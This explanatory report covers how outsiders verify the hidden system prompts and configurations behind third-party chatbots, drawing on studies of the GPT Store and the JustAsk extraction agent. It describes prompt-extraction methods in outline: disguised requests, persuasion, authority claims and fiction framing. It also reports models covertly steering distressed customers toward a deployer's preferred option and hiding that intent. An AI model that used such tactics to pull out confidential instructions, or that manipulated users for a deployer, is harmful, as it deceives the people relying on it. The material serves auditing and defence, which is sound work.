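# Verifying what system prompt or fine-tune sits behind a third-party chatbot

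## What can be hidden behind a chatbot, and what it means to verify it

A chatbot on a company's website is often a *wrapper*, a product that gets its answers from another company's model. Whoever sets up the chatbot and offers it to users is its *deployer*. The deployer picks the model, writes instructions that users normally don't see, and may attach documents, connect other software or pay for extra training. Together, these choices are the chatbot's *configuration*. Verifying a configuration means finding out what it contains or checking something the deployer has said about it. The person doing this is usually outside the company and has little more than the chat window to work with.

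Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched a public archive of the web for 17 chatbot plugins, which let site owners with little technical skill add a commercial model to a page. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. The count is rough because it omits the big customer-service suppliers and includes sites without a working chatbot. The researchers tried 200 sites by hand, and only 125 had a chatbot that worked.

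### One message through an airline's help bot

In a hypothetical case, an airline cancels a flight, and a passenger asks the help bot on the airline's website whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, adding that money is tight.

The chat window, or interface, sends this message to a server. In some of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, the website's own server passes the message straight to the model provider. In others, a plugin company sits in between, so three businesses handle the message before the user gets an answer.

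The server puts the *system prompt*, the deployer's instructions to the model, in front of the user's message. These instructions can set the model's name, its tone and the subjects it should refuse. Developers train models to give them more weight than anything the user types. The model developer's own rules rank above the system prompt, and Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) explain in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that a deployer cannot override them.

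The airline has also attached a file with its refund policy, and a search program copies the passages closest to the question into the model's input. A slanted paragraph in that file could bias the answer even if the system prompt were neutral. The model may also call tools, such as a booking lookup, whose results are added to the same input.

The model starts writing only at this point. It may be the base model as its maker sells it, or a *fine-tune*, a version whose internal parameters someone has changed through further training. The service may also route easy questions to a cheaper model. Finally, an output filter blocks or trims the text, and the passenger reads the reply.

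Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, compress this path into one line:

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

Here x is the user's message, θ is the system prompt, y is the reply, and the function f is whatever the service does to the model's output before the user sees it. In a plain chatbot f does nothing. In a service that strips out the model's reasoning and tool calls, f discards information. The formula has no separate symbol for files and tools, which amount to extra input beside x, and "LLM" includes any fine-tune. Verification is difficult because the passenger knows only x and y and would have to infer everything else, and many different combinations give the same y.

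The voucher exchange comes from a real experiment. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) put nearly this question to a model with no commercial instruction, and it recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When they added a system prompt telling it to promote the voucher, the model advised the same customer to take the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now". A fine-tune on old sales chats might yield the same sentence, and the passenger could not tell which method had produced it.

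### Three questions that come apart

Asking what is behind a chatbot can mean asking what its configuration is, whether that configuration matches a stated claim, or whether it has changed. Answering one of these questions can leave the other two open.

If a former employee leaks the airline's system prompt, anyone can read what the bot's instructions were on the day of the leak. But if the airline never made a public statement about those instructions, there is no claim to check against them. The leak also doesn't show what the instructions are today, because providers can rewrite them at short notice. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes such edits as a common quick fix when something goes wrong.

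Suppose instead that nothing leaks, but the airline states that its bot runs on a particular model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats such a claim as a statistical hypothesis. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the service gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the named model does. The hypothesis is that P = Q for every prompt users are likely to send. An auditor samples answers from the service and from a *reference copy*, a trusted instance of the named model, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. A clear mismatch shows that something differs, but not what. If the bot is a wrapper, the airline's system prompt shifts the answers even when the model is the right one, so the auditor needs either the same prompt on the reference copy or direct access to the *endpoint*, the network address at which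 the provider answers requests for that model.

An outsider can detect that a chatbot has changed without knowing its configuration or having a provider's claim to check. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) set each endpoint's randomness to its minimum, at which a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word. For a few prompts, two first words are almost exactly tied in probability, and the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie. The researchers recorded such prompts for 53 endpoints and sampled them again every day for 23 days to see whether one of the two words disappeared. Eight endpoints changed and stayed changed. According to the provider's public changelog, one of them changed because the provider had redirected an older Mistral model to an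 entirely different one. The method does not identify the cause of a change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints hourly for over four months with a related technique, and they did not try to distinguish a new fine-tune from an edited system prompt or different hardware.

A claim can also remain true after the configuration changes. If the airline rewrites its voucher instruction but keeps the model, the statement about the model is still true.

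### Who can see what, and why they care

The user sees only the conversation, and has most reason to worry about steering and undisclosed advertising. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With a search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, those figures fell to 40.7% and 14.6%. With a warning and a visible "Sponsored" tag, 55.5% chose a promoted book, which was not a statistically significant drop from 61.2%.

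Whether a chatbot steers customers depends on the model as well as the instruction. Of the 15 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, 14 pushed the option the deployer wanted, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed that option in at most 2.1% of replies. The scenarios were synthetic single exchanges with two options, so the rates may not carry over to long support chats.

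A platform that hosts other people's chatbots can see much more. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for *custom GPTs*, the chatbots that people build inside ChatGPT. The builder supplies instructions, files and connections to outside services, while the model runs on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI can therefore inspect nearly everything except what happens on those outside services, and it says it does not independently verify their privacy and security practices. A plugin company sees less, because it handles the airline's prompt but has to trust the model provider about the model. Platforms mostly want to know whether a chatbot is safe and follows their rules. A prompt can be unsafe or break the rules without any commercial motive. For example, *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of system prompts from 88 products,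 includes one that told the model to refuse emotional topics and to offer no guidance if the user persisted.

What outside auditors can verify depends on their access. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also describes outside-the-box access, which adds documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Some endpoints offer slightly more than black-box access because they return the probabilities the model gave to its candidate words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, do this.

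Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum an audit should have, because it gives evidence about the specific system under audit. Both can be right about a wrapper like the airline's chatbot. Its system prompt is not in the base model's parameters, so even full access to those parameters would reveal nothing about the prompt.

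Auditors' motives differ too. A developer who pays for a large model wants to know that a smaller, cheaper one is not answering instead. A researcher needs the same model next month to repeat an experiment, and a regulator who has assessed a system assumes it will not change.

A government buyer can ask for documents before signing a contract. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's guidance to US agencies, lets them request system prompts, information on filters and any fine-tuning that a reseller has added. The guidance is meant to keep ideological steering out of the models agencies buy. Vought acknowledges that resellers may have less information than the original developer.

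### The case for secrecy

Deployers have legitimate reasons to keep configurations private. A good system prompt takes work, and a competitor who gets it can copy much of the product with almost no effort. Publishing the exact wording of a safety rule also helps people get around it. Users seem to accept this. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 67.9% of 109 participants definitely wanted transparency about system prompts and another 21.1% said it depended on the situation, yet 72.5% agreed that security risks were a valid argument against it.

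These reasons support keeping the prompt's wording secret, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding its purpose. The airline could disclose that its bot favours vouchers without publishing any of the prompt. It could also show the prompt to independent auditors in confidence. Lin and colleagues propose this kind of review, with a public certificate for prompts that pass. In their sample, 34 of the 88 products had at least one instruction that worked against users. The sample consists of prompts that leaked or that companies released, so it is a poor guide to how common such instructions are among ordinary help bots.

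### Statements, behaviour and attestation

Evidence about a configuration comes from what the deployer says, how the chatbot behaves, or hardware attestation of the software that is running.

A deployer's statement may be a published prompt, a line on a help page or a document for a government buyer. It can cover every layer of the configuration, including files and filters that no outside test would reach. But its accuracy depends on the deployer's honesty and record-keeping.

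Behaviour means the chatbot's answers to ordinary or specially designed questions. It includes any system prompt coaxed out of the chatbot, since the model produced that text and models can be wrong even about which company made them. Behaviour shows what users encounter but is often poor evidence of its causes. Jiang and colleagues found that nine open models pushed the less suitable option in 13.9% of replies even with no commercial goal. They trained detectors to tell these spontaneous pushes from ones the deployer had ordered, and scored them by how often they ranked an ordered push above a spontaneous one, so guessing would give 50%. The score was 94.9% when the instruction was open. When the deployer also told the model to hide its goal, the score fell to 61.2%, and to 53.3% on commercial models that the detectors had not seen in training. Training on several styles of instruction,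 including hidden ones, raised the last figure to 84.3%. Detecting that a push exploited the customer's troubles remained feasible throughout, at about 90%. An auditor with only a transcript can therefore often show that the chatbot took advantage of the customer, but will find it harder to show that the deployer told it to.

Behavioural tests give probabilities, and one measure of how far to trust them is the *false-alarm rate*, the probability that a test flags an honest endpoint. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for catching substituted models, requires this rate to be at most 0.10 for every honest endpoint in its evaluation.

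*Power* is the probability that a test flags a dishonest endpoint. It depends on how much the substitute differs from the advertised model and on what share of the responses it produces, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) plots power against that share.

Neither a test's false-alarm rate nor its power means much alone. Cai and colleagues ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate against compressed versions of some smaller models, and its power was usually close to 5% too. In those cases, the test flagged compressed models about as often as it would have flagged honest providers, so passing it was almost no evidence that a provider was honest.

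*Attestation* replaces the deployer's word with evidence from the processor. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the computer that the operator cannot read or alter unnoticed, and the processor issues a cryptographically signed record of what it loaded there.

A *hash* is a short code that a fixed procedure computes from a file. Any edit to the file, even to a single comma, produces a different hash. If the airline publishes the hash of its system prompt today, an auditor who receives the prompt next year can recompute the hash and check whether the text is the same.

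A *digital signature* is a code that someone computes from a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message, though the message may still be false.

An attestation covers only what the processor measured. If the processor measured the program that runs the airline's bot, but that program later fetches its system prompt from another server, the airline can add the voucher instruction and every signature will still be valid.

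## The GPT Store: what studies of custom GPTs found

Custom GPTs are a simpler case than the airline's help bot because OpenAI hosts them all, so an outsider mainly has to find out what the builder added. When OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, it said people had already made more than 3 million of these chatbots. Far fewer were active in the store, about 159,000 a few weeks after it opened, according to an outside estimate cited in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026), a German guide for businesses that use custom GPTs.

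OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and has scheduled the main shutdown for 11 December 2026. The large studies of the store date from 2024 and 2025, when anyone with a ChatGPT account could still open a public GPT and question it.

### What a custom GPT contained and what its page showed

According to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*, builders could write instructions, upload files, add sample opening questions, and switch on built-in tools such as web search or image generation. They could also connect the GPT to outside services through "apps", which users linked to their own accounts, or "Actions", which called a web service the builder specified. A GPT could not have both apps and Actions. Builders could not fine-tune the model, so there was no retrained model to discover.

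Actions sent users' data outside OpenAI's systems. The builder wrote a *schema*, a structured description of the outside service and the data each request to it must contain. According to Wei and Xue, the model used the schema to determine whether the service was relevant to the user's question and to convert the user's words into the required fields. OpenAI's servers sent those fields to the service and incorporated the reply into the answer. For example, a travel GPT might send a city and two dates to a hotel-booking company.

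A schema therefore shows what data the builder asked the model to send, but not what the hotel company did with the dates or how it chose the hotels it sent back. The company could start favouring its most profitable rooms without anyone editing the GPT.

The public saw much less than this. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, a store page could include the GPT's name, icon, description, category, capabilities, opening questions and any ratings. It could also show the builder's name, verified social media profiles and a website on a domain the builder had proved they owned. A visitor could learn who had made a GPT and what the builder said it was for, but could not see its instructions.

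Within a company's shared ChatGPT account, or workspace, builders could let colleagues view a GPT's settings. OpenAI did not offer that permission for GPTs in the store or those shared by public link, so a builder who wanted to make the instructions public would have had to post them somewhere else. The fact that a store GPT's instructions were hidden is therefore not evidence of the builder's motives.

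Custom GPTs were easier to test from outside than many chatbots in one respect. OpenAI says that GPTs do not use saved memory, users' personal settings or previous conversations, so a researcher and an ordinary user started from the same configuration. However, OpenAI moved GPTs to a similar current model whenever it retired an old one, so a GPT's answers could change even if its builder changed nothing.

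### Getting the instructions out

The obvious way to learn a GPT's instructions was *prompt extraction*, recovering a hidden system prompt, or at least its meaning, by interacting with the chatbot. Yu, Wu and colleagues tried it in 2023, the year custom GPTs appeared. Their *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* showed that an outsider could obtain a GPT's instructions and uploaded files.

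Wei, Xue and their co-authors repeated the exercise on 10,000 GPTs in 2025. To get a balanced sample, they chose GPTs from different store categories and with different numbers of conversations. They measured the share of GPTs whose instructions could be extracted, which doesn't show how many of users' conversations took place with those GPTs.

The researchers used up to three stages for each GPT. They first asked openly for the instructions. If the GPT recognised the request and refused, they disguised it as a different text task whose output would reveal the instructions. If the GPT detected the disguised request too, they held a longer conversation about what the chatbot did and how, then asked it to help write instructions for a similar one.

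One or more single-message requests extracted the instructions from 98.8% of the roughly 10,000 GPTs. Longer conversations then produced a reconstruction of the instructions for half of the rest, leaving about 60 whose instructions were not recovered.

The 60 reconstructions are much less useful than the 9,880 extractions for verifying a configuration. A model that helps to write instructions for "a similar chatbot" will produce something that matches its visible functions. If the airline's bot were a custom GPT, the reconstruction could describe bookings, refunds and baggage rules accurately enough for a competitor to copy the product, but leave out the line about vouchers, the only one a passenger had reason to care about.

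Many builders had tried to prevent extraction by telling the model, within the instructions, to keep them confidential. Of the GPTs with some such defence, 77.5% still revealed their instructions in response to the basic requests. Simply stating that the instructions were secret did little to protect them. Longer defences generally worked better, especially if they included examples of hostile requests and the exact refusal to give in reply. Even these relied on the model to recognise an extraction attempt, because the secret text and the order to protect it were in the same input.

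Models can also paraphrase their instructions or invent ones that may look just as plausible. Wei and Xue therefore repeated their attempts on each GPT and checked whether the results were consistent. Consistent results make it unlikely that the model invented new text each time, but it could still be making the same mistake every time.

A smaller problem is that some of the researchers' requests quoted the stock sentence that opened most GPTs' instructions, to show the model where to begin. Because the researchers had supplied that sentence, its appearance at the start of the recovered text was no evidence that the rest was genuine. Distinctive details, such as an unusual rule or the name of an obscure product, are better evidence.

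The 98.8% figure also describes only the models that OpenAI was serving when the researchers ran their tests. OpenAI has since replaced models, and newer ones may leak their instructions more or less often.

### What the recovered instructions revealed

With thousands of instructions in hand, Wei and Xue looked for copying. They used *cosine similarity*, a standard way to compare texts. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the similarity is

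cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way.

The researchers found 119 pairs of GPTs that scored above 0.95. Near-duplicates were therefore rare in this sample, since ten thousand GPTs can form almost 50 million pairs. In two of the 119 pairs, GPTs from different builders had identical instructions, which the researchers regard as possible copyright infringement. The score cannot show who copied from whom, or whether both builders started from the same template.

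The findings on data collection matter more to users. Of the 1,568 GPTs in the sample that provided external services, 738 (47%) collected users' queries. This can be necessary for the service to work, since a GPT that searches a database of research papers has to send the search terms to the database. Wei and Xue explain that the risk is that people include personal details in their questions without thinking about where those details will be sent.

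Eight GPTs collected personal data, such as email addresses, that they did not need for their tasks. Finding them required two parts of the configuration: the schema, which showed that a GPT asked for an email address, and the instructions, which showed what the GPT was for. Both were necessary because asking for an email address makes sense for a newsletter service but not for a unit converter.

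Eight is a small number, and it depends on judgement. Wei and Xue used a language model to compare each GPT's stated functions with the data it requested, and people can disagree about what a service needs. The findings also cover only copying and data collection. A GPT instructed to push vouchers could have passed both checks, so the figure is not a count of all the GPTs that worked against their users.

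### What researchers learned without extraction

Researchers could get much of the evidence about Actions without tricking a chatbot. For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2025), Wu, Jaff and colleagues collected in May 2024 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions embedded in them.

OpenAI offered no way to download the GPTs on its platform, so the researchers turned to outside directories. They identified 13 sources. The largest, a list on the code-sharing site GitHub, yielded 85,377 GPTs. The researchers used the identifier in each link to request the GPT's *manifest* from OpenAI's servers. This file describes what the GPT does and includes the specifications of its Actions. If a GPT wasn't public, the server returned an error. Only 151 of the GPTs came from OpenAI's own store pages, where the researchers copied featured ones by hand. The collection is large,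 but it is limited to GPTs that other people had chosen to index.

The Actions' specifications contained 40,261 descriptions of data, which developers wrote in different languages and without a common vocabulary. One developer might ask for "city, state" while another asked, in French, for the name of a municipality. Three researchers sorted a random sample of 1,000 descriptions into types, starting from the list that Google's Android uses for phone apps and adding new types when none fit. They then gave the sorted examples to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which classified the rest.

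The Actions collected 145 types of data in 24 categories, and a fifth of the Actions collected ten or more items each. Wu and colleagues also found Actions built for advertising or tracking. Actions from outside companies collected 6.03% more items on average than those from the GPT's own maker. When a GPT had several Actions, the model read all their specifications in the same input, which could expose information meant for one service to another.

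Wu and colleagues then compared what each Action requested with what its privacy policy disclosed. A language model picked out the policy's statements about data collection and judged each requested item against them. The researchers sorted the results into five groups:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear | The policy mentions a timestamp for each request, and the Action asks for a time. |
| Vague | The policy covers any data the user posts, and the Action asks for a script. |
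| Omitted | The policy mentions only a name and mailing address, and the Action asks for an email address. |
| Ambiguous | The policy denies collecting personal data and elsewhere describes using it. |
| Incorrect | The policy denies collecting personal information, and the Action asks for the user's fitness level. |

Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. Most of the data types that Actions collected were missing from their privacy policies, so a user who read the policy first would usually not have learned everything the Action collected.

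The method works because an Action's schema is better evidence than its privacy policy of what data the Action requests. The schema has to be roughly accurate, because the model uses it to fill in a request that the outside service will accept. If a developer deleted the email field from the schema, the model would have no instruction to send an email address. The Action would still work if the privacy policy were wrong. A determined developer could still disguise what the Action collects by labeling a field "context" and receiving much of the conversation in it.

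OpenAI required builders to supply a valid web address for each Action's privacy policy before publishing a GPT with Actions. GPTs without Actions didn't need a policy. Checking a link is easy to automate, but all five kinds of policy in the table could pass that check, and the 5.8% figure suggests that a working link guaranteed little.

Together, the studies by Wei and Xue and by Wu and colleagues used manifests to show what data Actions requested across a very large number of GPTs, and extracted instructions to show how a much smaller number were supposed to behave. Neither study could track data after it reached an outside server.

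### What OpenAI could see, and what it checked

OpenAI already held every GPT's configuration, so it didn't need to extract anything. It could have run Wu and colleagues' full analysis on every GPT and included the private instructions.

OpenAI made only a modest promise about how it would use this access. It says that it "may" automatically check a GPT against its sharing and policy requirements before the builder can publish it or share it more widely. If the check blocked publication, the builder could change the GPT and try again, keep it private or, in some cases, appeal. The builder could not edit the GPT during an appeal, so the disputed version stayed fixed.

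Builders with the right subscription could keep editing a GPT after publishing it. Their changes stayed in a draft until they updated the live GPT, and OpenAI does not mention a new check in its description of that step. For example, a builder could have published a harmless travel assistant in March and added an instruction in April to favor hotels that paid a commission. Store approval was therefore weaker evidence about the version a user met later than about the version OpenAI had checked.

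Wu and colleagues thought enforcement was weak. At the time of their research, OpenAI said that it might not review the apps on its platform, and they cite GPTs that broke its rules and disappeared only after someone drew public attention to them. Their own data provide stronger evidence, since 9.1% of GPTs embedded Actions that collected passwords, access tokens or other security credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. Some of these Actions may have collected a token only to log the user in to a service, but the rule forbade that too. The researchers found the violations in files that OpenAI's own servers had sent them, so OpenAI could have found them by checking the same information.

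OpenAI still could not see what happened inside outside services, and these services also weakened one of its protections for users. OpenAI says that builders cannot view individual users' conversations with their GPTs, which protects users when a GPT is made only of instructions and files. But with an Action, relevant parts of the user's input may go to an outside service, which the builder can run. ChatGPT sometimes asked users to approve a transfer first, depending on how the GPT was set up and what the Action did.

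According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, administrators at large organisations could block GPTs from outside the organisation or allow only those that a workspace owner had approved. They could also limit Actions in GPTs made inside the workspace to a list of permitted web domains. An employer could read the configuration of an in-house GPT if its maker shared the settings. This permission did not exist for GPTs from the public store, so an owner who approved one apparently relied on the same public page as everyone else.

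### The end of custom GPTs

OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with *plugins*, packages that can combine instructions, reference files and connections to outside services. Plugins work in both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) reported in October.

The change affects every ChatGPT plan. People with personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, creation also ended in affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026, except in FedRAMP workspaces, which serve US government users. Existing GPTs remain usable until their retirement date.

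For most GPTs that date is 11 December 2026. FedRAMP workspaces, and Enterprise customers with an approved deferral, have a later date, but sources differ on what it is. Several of OpenAI's help pages give 11 February 2027, while Januschewsky, who worked through OpenAI's retirement FAQ on 7 December, reports 28 February. OpenAI tells customers to follow the notice in their own workspace.

A builder can convert a GPT into a plugin, but the result may be a substantially different product. According to Januschewsky, the instructions become a *skill*, a reusable set of directions for a particular task, and the files and connected apps also transfer. Actions, which produced the most specific privacy findings, do not transfer, and neither do the builder's choice of model or the sharing settings. ChatGPT copies the last published version and ignores unpublished drafts. A migrated plugin's instructions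 are therefore good evidence of the GPT's final public instructions, provided that nobody has edited them since, but not of earlier versions.

New plugins start out private, and OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement. Once a GPT is gone, nobody can question it again or compare a saved copy of its instructions with the live version, though users keep their past conversations. Januschewsky found nothing in the FAQ about exporting the instructions and files of a GPT that its builder never migrates, and advises builders to copy them beforehand.

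Plugins also make it harder to tell whose instructions influenced an answer. People normally opened a custom GPT by name or mentioned it in a chat, so they knew that a third party had shaped the replies. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant to a request. Someone who installed a shopping plugin in spring might ask ChatGPT about headphones in autumn and not realize that the plugin's instructions had influenced the answer.

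OpenAI checks plugins that developers submit to its public directory. It gives developers automated findings about a plugin's skills and descriptive details, and requires the public web addresses to work and to identify the same publisher as the submission. Some plugins also carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness, but OpenAI says the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy and security review. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes a scan of user-uploaded skills that can block a risky file or mark it for review, and also warns against relying on the scan alone.

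It is still unclear whether people who install a public plugin can read its instructions. OpenAI tells users to review a plugin's description, skills, apps and setup requirements before they install it. The instructions are in the skills, but OpenAI's help pages do not specify whether users can read the skills in full or see only each skill's name and a one-line summary, which would give them about as much information as a store page did.

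Workspace administrators can see more, at least for skills created in their own organisation, which they can open and download. They can also import plugins from a GitHub repository, where they may be able to read the source files. These imports can update daily, so the files may change after an administrator has read them.

Eligible owners and administrators can export a catalogue of the public directory, with details of the plugins and their skills, developers' names, version information and the date each plugin was added. OpenAI describes it as a daily snapshot that may be up to 48 hours old. The GPT Store had no equivalent, so Wu and colleagues had to assemble their list from other people's directories. An administrator could compare exports from different days to notice that a plugin had moved to a new version, even if they couldn't read what had changed in its instructions.

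## Forty-one commercial models: is the recovered prompt the real one?

The researchers who questioned 10,000 custom GPTs could assume that builders had given the GPTs instructions. Someone who extracts a system prompt from an ordinary chatbot often can't be sure that it was given one, and has no original to compare the text with. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tried to get round this by comparing a model's answers with one another. In January 2026 they ran an automated program, JustAsk, against 41 commercial models. They report, in a study they later revised, that it recovered the system prompt of all 41.

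This figure is based on a definition of success that doesn't involve the real prompt, so it doesn't show that an outsider can read the hidden instructions of almost any model on the market.

### How JustAsk decides that it has succeeded

JustAsk is a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs and adjust its approach based on the results. It reached its 41 targets through the OpenRouter gateway. The researchers counted 12 closed models that customers can use only as a service, 23 models with parameters that anyone can download, and six community fine-tunes.

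The agent had 28 techniques to choose from, half of them using a single message and half a longer conversation. Some disguised the request by changing its format or language. Others relied on persuasion, such as a claim of authority or a small request that led to a larger one. The agent had 20 attempts for each model, and each time it picked the technique with the highest value of

r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

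Here r is that technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the number of attempts so far with all techniques. The second term is large for techniques the agent has hardly tried. Suppose the agent has made eight attempts in total. A technique that worked in two of its four tries scores about 1.5, while one that failed in its only try scores about 2.0, so the agent tries the second technique again.

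The search ends when an attempt succeeds. The agent doesn't have the real prompt, so Zheng and colleagues judge success by how closely the answers agree with each other. They turn each answer into a vector and compare the vectors by cosine similarity, the measure Wei and Xue used to look for copied GPTs. One score compares answers from the same technique, and a second compares answers from different techniques. The two scores must average at least 0.7.

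For GPT-5.2-codex, an OpenAI coding model, the two scores were 0.846 and 0.809, an average of about 0.83. UI-TARS, a ByteDance model, scored 0.817 when the agent repeated a technique but only 0.613 across techniques, and it still passed with an average of 0.715. Six of the 41 models passed with one of their two scores below 0.7.

As with the custom GPTs, agreement can't rule out a model that repeats the same mistake. JustAsk adds a further problem because its agent also uses agreement to decide which techniques to keep using. It will favor a technique that always draws out the same bland self-description over one that draws out different, partly accurate fragments.

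The researchers chose a threshold of 0.7 after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts, and the headline result depends heavily on that choice. Thirty-seven models pass at 0.75, 30 at 0.80, and only 19 (46.3%) at 0.85. The scores are also hard to reconcile with a caption in the appendix, which gives same-technique scores for two models and cross-technique scores for 32, while its table lists both for all 41.

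### What the recovered text contained

Zheng and colleagues also graded the quality of the recovered text, and this result is much weaker than the headline. The text was verbatim for only one of the 41 models (2%), Grok. For another 12 (29%), it described specific rules in some detail. For the remaining 28 (68%), it gave little more than the model's identity and general commitments to being helpful, harmless and honest.

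The study's own example of a success belongs in the last group. Two techniques each produced an answer from an unnamed model. Both answers name the company that made the model, list helpfulness, safety and honesty as its principles, and mention that it declines harmful requests. The researchers describe their similarity of 0.891 as "successful extraction with high confidence". But developers train most commercial assistants to behave like this, and many would describe themselves in much the same way with no system prompt at all. The two answers could agree because the model has learned one way to talk about itself.

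Some of the 41 models may well have had no system prompt to recover. JustAsk called the models directly through an application programming interface (API), the connection that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model, so there was no deployer in between to add instructions. A provider can add a hidden prompt, and Grok's answers suggest that xAI did. But a request can also reach a model without a system prompt, in which case any "recovered prompt" is the model's description of its training, or an invention.

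The agreement score can't separate these cases, as two of the more resistant models illustrate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a verbatim document to share. That denial may have been correct, yet the study counts the extraction as a success, with an agreement score of 0.874. GPT-5.2-codex resisted for 11 turns, and in the last few the agent asked for a complete template framed as fiction. A capable model can write a convincing fictional system prompt whether or not it has a real one.

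Jiang, Jin and He (2024) ran a useful control experiment in *PromptKeeper*. They gave two small open models real instructions from the GPT Store and tried to extract them. They also ran the same attacks on the models with no system prompt and compared the answers with the same instructions. On the Llama model, direct extraction requests produced text with an average similarity to the true instructions of 0.91 when the model had them and 0.73 when it didn't. When they asked ordinary questions and had a second program reconstruct the instructions from the answers, the average similarity was 0.91 with the instructions and 0.83 without.

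So an attempt to recover a prompt that wasn't there scored above 0.7. The comparison with JustAsk is not exact, because Jiang, Jin and He measured similarity to the truth rather than agreement between answers, and they made their vectors with an older program, which can put scores on a different scale. Even so, a 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same model would score with no prompt.

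PromptKeeper is a defence against prompt leaks, and it creates another difficulty for auditors. When it detects that a reply is about to leak the system prompt, it discards the reply and generates a new one from a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. An auditor who kept asking would keep getting answers shaped by the dummy prompt, and those answers could closely agree with each other. The defence needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, so it suits a company that runs its own model better than one that builds its chatbot on a closed model.

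### Checks against known prompts

For some products, the real system prompt is available from another source. Zheng and colleagues made several comparisons between recovered and real prompts in the study and added one on *System Prompt Open* (2026), their public gallery of recovered prompts.

| Known text | Result | Independent of JustAsk? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, published by xAI | Similarity 0.89 | Yes |
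| Gemini CLI's prompt | Similarity 0.872 | Yes |
| Prompts of five products | Average similarity 0.703 | Yes |
| Claude Code prompt, from the installed software | Similarity 0.94 for one component | Yes |
| Claude Code source, leaked in March 2026 | 85–95% accuracy | Yes, but graded by the same team |
| Test prompts placed in four models | Correlation of 0.94 between agreement and accuracy | No |

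The Grok result is good evidence that extraction can work. xAI had published the prompt, and JustAsk recovered its structure and specific product information. But Grok also revealed more than any other model in the study and was the only one to give verbatim text, so its score is weak evidence about the 28 models that produced generalities.

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding tool, and its code is public. Its score of 0.872 is almost as high as Grok's, but the five-product average of 0.703 suggests that neither is typical. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, placed known prompts in five models and counted an extraction as successful only if its similarity to the true prompt was at least 0.9. Grok would narrowly miss that threshold, and Gemini CLI and the five-product average would also fall below it. The comparison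 is rough because the two teams may not have made their vectors in the same way, but it shows how much the definition of "success" can vary between studies.

The most informative check is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which divides work among several components, each with its own system prompt. Unlike a bare model behind an API, it definitely had detailed instructions, because other people had found them in the software that users install. For the component that explores files without changing them, the prompt JustAsk recovered had a similarity of 0.94 to the one found in the software.

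In March 2026 a file in the published package exposed Claude Code's source, and the researchers compared it with what JustAsk had recovered in January. They report 85–95% accuracy. The errors they list are more useful to an auditor than the percentage. One recovered prompt left out one forbidden installation command, and another added short reasons that were not in the source. The worst omission was two whole sections and about 40% of the detailed rules on code style.

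The source leaked after the extraction, so JustAsk could not have copied from the leak, although much of the prompt text was already available in the installed package. Extraction can evidently recover most of a long, real prompt, but it can also drop whole sections without any sign that they are missing.

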